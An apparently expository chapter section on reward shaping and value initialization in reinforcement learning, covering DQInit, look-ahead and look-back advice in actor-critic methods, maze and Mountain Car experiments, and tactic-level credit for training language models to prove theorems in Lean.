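Klink and colleagues compared several methods with a deep Q-network that steered a point mass along a narrow path while a drift pushed it off course. Each step cost 1 until the mass reached the goal, and falling off the path sent it back to the start. The agents first learned an easier task with no drift or path, where the reward was minus the squared distance to the goal. The optimal Q-values of this task are a quadratic function, which a specialized method learned from 2,000 steps. They then tested the following learners in the harder task, with 100 runs each:

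- a network that learned the harder task from scratch
- a network that learned the easier task first and then continued with the same weights
- the quadratic function, kept fixed, plus a trained network
- a network with a shaping reward based on the quadratic function
- the fixed function and the shaping reward together

Continuing with the same weights gave no improvement over learning from scratch. The fixed function improved performance, the shaping reward improved it drastically, and the combination did better still. By the identity, the third learner is equivalent to one with look-ahead advice and the biased greedy policy. The combination is also an offset learner, whose offset is the sum of the quadratic function and the shaping potential. Its success suggests that the size of the offset mattered, which is plausible because the two tasks' rewards were on different scales.

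The result is weak evidence against pretrained weights. The pretrained network had learned the easier task by itself over 10,000 steps, and its Q-values were less accurate than the quadratic function. A fairer test would have fitted the network to the quadratic function before the harder task began.

Two other experiments by Klink and colleagues used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a new function to targets computed from recorded experience. In one, a car had to climb a hill, and its mass increased from 0.8 to 1.0 to 1.2 over successive tasks. In the other, the walls of a maze grew over ten tasks. In both, a learner that kept the old functions fixed and added a new one for each change did better than one that carried a single function forward. In the maze, the single function deteriorated before it reached the final task, while the sum of functions led to an optimal policy.

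The sum also had more capacity, since it gained a function with each change. A control learner that grew the same way but trained only on the final maze failed to find a good route, so extra capacity alone was not enough. The extra capacity could still account for part of the sum's advantage over the single function.

In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) fitted a Q-network to values supplied by a language model. GPT-4o provided a list of state-action pairs with positive Q-values for helpful actions and zero or negative ones for unhelpful actions. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the program adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference from these values. Because the weights are shared, the fit can also change the values of pairs not on the list.

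Across 20 environments, this method did 16.87 per cent better on average than the best baseline. The gain can't be attributed to the fitted Q-values alone, because the program also trained the agent's policy directly to imitate the recommended actions and avoid the others. It also started 20 agents and discarded the 10 that performed worst early on, which would raise the average score even if the supplied values were useless. Wu compared the method with rewards written by language models but not with potential-based shaping.

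### DQInit

Mehimeh (2025), in *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that avoids fitting the weights before training and lets the transferred values fade. The method, DQInit, blends the network's estimate with a value from earlier tasks:

Q̃(s, a) = K(s, a) Q_θ(s, a) + (1 − K(s, a)) Q_old(s, a)

K is called knownness. It is zero for a pair the agent has never tried and rises to 1 with the number of visits N:

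K = (N/m)ᵖ

In a continuous task, the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the program divides the states into small cells and counts visits per cell and action. The numbers m and p control how long the old values last. In Mountain Car, Mehimeh used m = 100 and p = 10, so K is only about 0.001 after 50 visits and passes one half at the 94th. In Cart Pole, with m = 20 and p = 1, the old and new values have equal weight after 10 visits. Because the old values fade with visits rather than with training time, a state that the agent first reaches late in training still gets their full benefit.

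The agent can use the blend in three ways. It can choose actions by Q̃, which leaves the TD updates unchanged and so resembles the fading bias of PIES. It can also train the network to stay close to Q̃. The penalty for this is the squared difference between Q_θ and Q̃, which works out as

(1 − K)² (Q_θ − Q_old)²

At K = 0.5, the penalty is a quarter of its original size. The third option trains the network's policy to resemble the policy implied by Q_old and does not use K to fade the effect.

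All of these differ from a fixed offset, which stays in the Q-value permanently and leaves the network to learn only the remainder. With DQInit, the network has to learn the full value, but bad old values lose their influence on the blend once the agent has visited a state-action pair often enough.

Mehimeh tested the method on variations of three standard control tasks. Mountain Car had random noise in its velocity, Cart Pole had poles of different lengths, and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm, had links of different lengths. For each, the old values came from tables learned alongside the networks on 30 earlier tasks, and the results are averages over 30 new tasks. Using these tables worked at least as well as using the networks themselves, and the program didn't need to store 30 networks.

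The baselines were policy distillation, which trains the agent to imitate the average of several expert networks, and Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), which lets an expert choose some of the actions early in training. Mehimeh reports these comparisons as learning curves:

| Task | Policy distillation | JSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Good start, similar final result to DQInit | – |
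| Acrobot | Good start, worse final policy | – |
| Cart Pole | Poor start, slow learning | Better start than DQInit, weaker later |

Choosing actions by the blend alone gave a strong start, but performance often declined later. Adding the penalty improved the long-term results, and combining all three uses was the most stable. Imitating the old policy without the penalty worked poorly in Cart Pole, possibly because the values there are larger.

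Further tests on 10 variations of each task measured the effect of m and p. In Cart Pole, the chosen settings gave an average return of 178.9 over all of training and 197.1 over the last 100 episodes, out of a maximum of 200. Mehimeh also multiplied each return by the average knownness of the pairs the agent visited. Dividing the result by the return gives a rough estimate of that average, which indicates how far the old values had faded. Over the last 100 episodes, it was about 98 per cent in Mountain Car, 88 per cent in Cart Pole and 77 per cent in Acrobot. The old values therefore still made up nearly a quarter of the blend in Acrobot, so the agent's final performance there doesn't show what the network could do alone.

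DQInit shows that transferred values can help a deep Q-network in small control tasks, but Mehimeh did not compare it with shaping or a fixed offset. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare shaping, a fixed offset and pretrained weights using the same potential. The shaped and offset learners would have to behave the same apart from chance, so such an experiment would mainly compare pretrained weights with the other two. Testing good and bad potentials on networks of different sizes would show when a permanent offset works better than pretrained weights, which the network can unlearn.

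## Policy-gradient and actor-critic learners

The learners described so far estimate Q-values and derive their actions from them. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. The policy π(a|s; θ) gives the probability of each action in a state, and training changes its weights θ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Such a learner may have no value estimates, so a designer may have no value table or network to initialize to the potential. The effect of shaping depends on whether the learner uses complete returns or, like Q-learning, relies on estimates of the rewards still to come.

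### A potential as a baseline

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, finishes an episode and then makes one update for each step:

θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a|s; θ)

G is the return from that step onwards, and moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(a|s; θ) makes the chosen action more likely.

Potential-based shaping changes the return from G to G − Φ(s), because the shaping rewards telescope. Averaged over the actions the agent might have chosen in s, the extra term contributes a multiple of

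Φ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Φ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = 0

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the expected update is the same with and without shaping. Φ(s) is a baseline, meaning a quantity that the learner subtracts from the return and that doesn't depend on the chosen action. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), baselines can greatly reduce the variance of the updates.

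Suppose that in the A-B-G example the agent goes from A to B, turns back, returns to B and reaches the goal. Its returns from the four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so every update makes the action taken more likely, even turning back. With the accurate potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, these become −0.171, −0.19, 0 and 0. Turning back now becomes less likely, but so does the first move to the right, which was correct, because a mistake followed it.

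The potential does not affect the initial policy, so the first episode is the same with or without it. After an episode with no task reward, an unshaped learner makes no update. A shaped learner makes the actions it just took less likely if the potentials are positive and more likely if they are negative. These changes cancel on average, but in a single run a positive potential pushes the agent towards actions it hasn't tried, much as optimistic initial values do.

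An accurate potential doesn't always reduce the variance. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with one choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, where p is the probability of choosing the better action. The policy is a softmax with a single weight. For a potential Φ, the variance of the update works out as

p(1 − p)(1 − p − Φ)²

| p | No potential | Φ = p, the policy's own value | Φ = 1, the optimal value |
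|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0.0729 |

Once p is above 2/3, even using the policy's exact value as the potential makes the updates noisier than using no potential. Using the optimal value makes them less noisy for a poor policy in this task but noisier for a good one, and in longer tasks it can make them noisier for a poor policy too. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that a positive potential raises the variance if it is more than twice the return of every action. For example, an agent with a poor policy may collect only 0.1 from a state whose optimal return is 1, whichever action it takes first. Shaping with the optimal return changes 0.1 to −0.9, which makes every update from that state nine times as large without adding any information about which action is better.

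### Advice about actions biases the gradient

Look-ahead advice defines its potential over state-action pairs, so it subtracts Φ(s, a) from the return. This term depends on the chosen action, so it doesn't average to zero in the policy gradient. The earlier warning Φ(B, left) = −1 therefore adds 1 to the return for going left in B, and REINFORCE learns to turn back there.

A Q-learner avoids this by adding the potential back when it chooses an action. A policy-gradient learner draws its actions from π, so the program has to add Φ(s, a) to the return before the update instead. This changes the return from G − Φ(s, a) back to G, so REINFORCE learns exactly as it would without advice, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

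The program could instead add back the average effect of the potential over all the actions in the state. This also keeps the expected update correct, and the advice still affects the variance. *Action-depedent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (2017) develops a general method of this kind, with baselines that depend on the action. However, in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that learned baselines of this kind did not reduce variance more than state baselines in common benchmarks. They traced the earlier reported gains to implementation details. A correction that only changes the variance also can't direct the agent's first choices. To do that, the designer has to build the advice into the starting policy, for example by adding Φ(s, a) to the softmax's input scores.

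### Advice with a critic

Actor-critic methods train two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic V(s) estimates the return from each state. After each step, the critic moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), and the actor uses the TD error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

in place of the return. The program no longer has to wait for the end of the episode, and advice can have an effect while the critic is still inaccurate.

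For look-ahead advice, Xiao and colleagues train the critic on the advised reward and add Φ(s, a) to the TD error only in the actor's update. (Their printed critic update has the wrong sign and would move the estimate away from its target.) Apart from the critic's current estimate V(s), the actor's signal is then

r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV(s′)

Once the critic is accurate, V(s′) is lower than the original value by the average potential in s′. The two potential terms cancel on average, so the gradient is unbiased.

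Early in training, when the critic's estimates are still zero, this signal includes the next action's potential but not the current action's. With the warning against left in B, an agent that moves from A to B and turns back gets −0.9 for the move from A and nothing for turning back. Although the warning is correct, it therefore discourages the agent from entering B until the critic learns to compensate. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that look-ahead advice can make a good action look bad because of the action that follows it.

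Look-back advice doesn't need the extra term in the actor's update. The amount it subtracts for the previous state-action pair is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so it acts as a baseline. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that subtracting any function of earlier states and actions causes no bias, provided the rest of the estimate is right on average.

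That condition can fail for look-back advice. The bonus Φ(s, a) depends on the action, and the critic's estimate for the next state has to offset it. A critic that receives only the next state as input can't distinguish how the agent got there, so it learns an average deduction, as one-step Sarsa did. With the mistaken recommendation Φ(B, left) = 0.5 and an agent that always goes right in A, the actor's signal favours turning back until the agent does so on 62 per cent of its visits to B. At that point the two actions look equally good, and the agent needs an average of 5.3 moves to reach the goal instead of 2.

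This happens even if the critic is a table and has fully converged. In the theorem by Xiao and colleagues, the critic's error bounds the gradient that remains at the end of training, and they expect this error to be small if the critic is flexible enough. In this example, the critic's estimate for A settles at 0.56, while the average advised return from A is 0.34. Using complete returns would remove the error.

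### Puddles and a mountain car

Xiao and colleagues tested both kinds of advice in a 10×10 grid with a puddle across one row. The agent had to jump over the puddle, and each jump succeeded with probability 0.2. Each action gave a reward of −0.05, and reaching the goal gave 1,000. Two cells next to the goal looked identical to the agent although they required different moves, so the best policy had to choose at random there. The state-action potential was high for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal, and a simpler state potential was high beyond the puddle.

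Agents with look-back advice took about 25 episodes to learn to reach the goal, compared with 125 for agents without advice. The state potential helped slightly. With look-ahead advice, rewards rose quickly at first, but the agents still took about as many episodes to learn as those without advice.

The second task was a version of Mountain Car in which the agent chooses how hard to push. Reaching the top gives a reward of 100, and each push subtracts the square of its force, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal can learn to stay still. The state potential was the car's horizontal position, and the action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of travel and 0 otherwise. Each method had ten runs.

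| Method | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10% |
| State potential | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | 40% |
| Look-back advice | 100% |

The two kinds of advice used the same potential, so the difference between 40 and 100 per cent comes from how the agents received the advice. The comparison with the state potential is less informative, because a potential based on position discourages the car from backing up to gain speed. The success of look-back advice doesn't show that it is unbiased, because an incompletely cancelled bonus helps when the recommended actions are good. Pushing in the direction of travel is good advice in this task, and neither experiment tested bad advice.

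*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extended the method to several agents that share information during training but act separately afterwards. For potentials that depend on the action, it used only look-back advice, because the agents learned from stored transitions, which don't include the next action, and noisy estimates of that action could make the rewards oscillate. In three tasks, including one where a group of predators had to catch a faster prey, agents with advice learned faster and received more reward than agents with only the sparse task reward.

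### A potential as a starting critic

Wiewiora's equivalence has a direct counterpart for state potentials in actor-critic learning. Let one learner receive shaping rewards and have the critic V. Its TD error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

which can be rearranged as

δ = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

This is the TD error of an unshaped learner whose critic is higher by Φ. If the two critics start with this difference, both learners make the same updates to actor and critic, so the difference persists. In the form Khabibullaev and Dandekar give, lowering the critic by Φ cancels the shaping. The proof needs no assumption about how the agent chooses actions from its values, because the actor doesn't use them.

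A shaped learner whose critic starts at zero is therefore the same as an unshaped one whose critic starts at Φ. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says Wiewiora's result amounts to starting the state values at Φ(s), which is literally true here. As with Q-networks, the potential must be added to a neural critic's output as a fixed offset. The earlier conditions on terminal states, time limits and reward normalization also apply.

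How much the starting critic matters depends on how the actor uses TD errors. Schulman and colleagues introduced generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the errors from the current step onwards, multiplying each successive one by a further factor of γλ. If the critic starts at zero, the shaping rewards initially contribute

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − λ)γ[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the signal for the action in s₀. At λ = 1 only the baseline −Φ(s₀) is left, as in REINFORCE. For smaller λ, the actor also gets credit for the potentials of the states it reaches afterwards. With the typical values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this credit fades over about 17 steps. A state potential can therefore guide an actor-critic learner as well as change the variance of its updates, but only until the critic has learned to offset it.

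Schulman and colleagues point out that generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a form of reward shaping. The TD error is the task reward shaped with the critic as the potential, and GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards under the steeper discount γλ. A learner that uses GAE therefore already has a potential, the critic, which it improves during training, and the designer's potential only adds to it.

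This may be why a perfect potential helps less than one might expect. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO as a broker in a simulated market. PPO uses GAE and limits how far each update can change the policy. They calculated the optimal return of every state and used it as the potential, so each shaped reward measured, on average, exactly how far the action was from the best one. Over five pairs of runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, which is consistent with either a large benefit or some harm.

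The standard deviation of the reward per step also rose by about 75 per cent, probably because the potential too varied with random market changes. The learner had to average out this noise over episodes of 5,000 steps.

### Mazes with a limited view

The lava maze described earlier comes from a larger test of state potentials with PPO. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, in 9×9 mazes divided by a line of wall or lava. The maze changed every episode. The agents had no memory and saw only a square of 7×7 or 5×5 cells in front of them, while the program calculated the potentials from the full map. The straight-line and shortest-route potentials both rose from −1 at the start to zero at the goal.

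The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, so a higher number means faster or more reliable learning.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-route potential helped where unshaped agents had trouble finding the gap. In the lava task with the 7×7 view, unshaped agents had not crossed the line in 88 per cent of the episodes that timed out. The evidence for a benefit over no shaping was borderline with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). Unshaped agents already did well in the wall task, so there was little room for improvement. The straight-line potential slowed learning in that task with the 5×5 view (p = 0.002).

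### Why lava looked good at first

In the lava task, agents shaped with the straight-line potential ended more than twice as many of their episodes in lava during the first 500,000 steps as unshaped agents did. The share rose from 22.5 to 53.3 per cent with the larger view and from 18.7 to 58.2 per cent with the smaller view. With the smaller view, the shortest-route potential also more than doubled the share, to 43.0 per cent.

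The zero potential of terminal states helps explain this, because it gives the step into lava a positive shaping reward. By the equivalence, the agent behaves like an unshaped one whose critic starts at Φ. Halfway to the goal, this critic initially predicts a return of −0.5, although no outcome in the task is worse than zero. Dying gives a return of zero, 0.5 better than predicted, so the actor makes the fatal step more likely. Once the critic has learned the cell's true value V(s), the same step has a TD error of −V(s), and the actor learns to avoid it.

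Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava by 0.118 to keep agents away. This did not detectably improve learning, and 56.3 per cent of early episodes ended in lava. An agent that enters such a cell loses the extra 0.118 but gets it back by stepping into the lava, because the shaping reward for that step is minus the potential of the cell it leaves.

Adding 1 to all the non-terminal potentials would make them zero or positive along the route, so stepping into lava halfway would give a shaping reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The equivalent critic would then start optimistic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this shift only in the task without lava. Its drawback is that the step into the goal also gets a negative shaping reward.

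### Agents that went in loops

They tried the shift because of a different failure. In the wall task with the small view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-route potential moved in loops and never learned to reach the goal. A possible cause was the small shaping reward for standing still at a negative potential, which was 0.01 per step at the starting distance. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The shift turns the reward for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned, so that reward cannot fully explain the failure.

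Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may have been unable to learn V − Φ from a view as small as 5×5, or that reward normalization may have played a part, but they tested neither explanation. The size of the potential makes the first plausible. A competent agent's expected return rises only from about 0.84 at the start to 0.96 next to the goal, while the potential rises by about 0.9. The critic can therefore do reasonably well without shaping by giving nearly the same estimate everywhere, but with shaping its estimates have to fall by about 0.8 along the route, even though many places look alike in the agent's view. Scaling the potential down would make the critic's task easier, but they didn't vary the scale.

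### Step-level credit in theorem proving

Potentials also appear in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), which describes training language models to write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Normally the model gets a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, has no critic. It samples several proofs of the same theorem, compares each reward with the group's average and gives every token of a proof the same credit.

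Kim and Yun added a score for each tactic. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the score and credits the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines what it does.

They justify these scores with an ideal potential, the probability that the model can complete the proof from its current point. This potential is positive until the first error, when it falls to zero, so a mistake reduces the reward, unlike the step into lava. If the potential were exact, its change over one tactic would measure how much better or worse that tactic was than the model's average choice. Summing the changes through the end of the proof would turn them back into a baseline, as in REINFORCE, so the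 potential can assign credit to particular tactics only if each tactic receives only its own change.

The actual scores only approximate this ideal and don't come from a state potential. The same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof succeeds and −0.05 if the model makes a mistake later. Kim and Yun show that the scores within any single proof can be written as differences in potential, but the potential depends on the proof. It would have to start at −5 for a valid proof with five tactics and at −8 for one with eight, although both start from the same theorem. The 1999 theorem therefore doesn't apply. Kim and Yun call the ideal potential a "normative model" and don't claim that the scores are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, comes closer to the ideal by estimating potentials from groups of sampled runs and using their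 one-step differences as credit.

The gains from the tactic scores were modest. On MiniF2F, a collection of formalized competition problems, one model given 64 attempts per problem solved 56.7 per cent before this training, 57.9 per cent after training on the outcome alone and 59.2 per cent after training with the tactic scores. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, all three figures were about 19 per cent. A version that summed the scores of later tactics reached only 57.5 per cent on MiniF2F.

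A failed proof of an olympiad problem shows a limitation of the scores. The model substituted a series of specific numbers into the given equation, which Lean accepted, and then called a tactic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Only that last step counted as an error. The chance of completing the proof had probably fallen much earlier, when the model chose an unproductive approach, but the earlier tactics all got the milder penalty because each was valid in itself.
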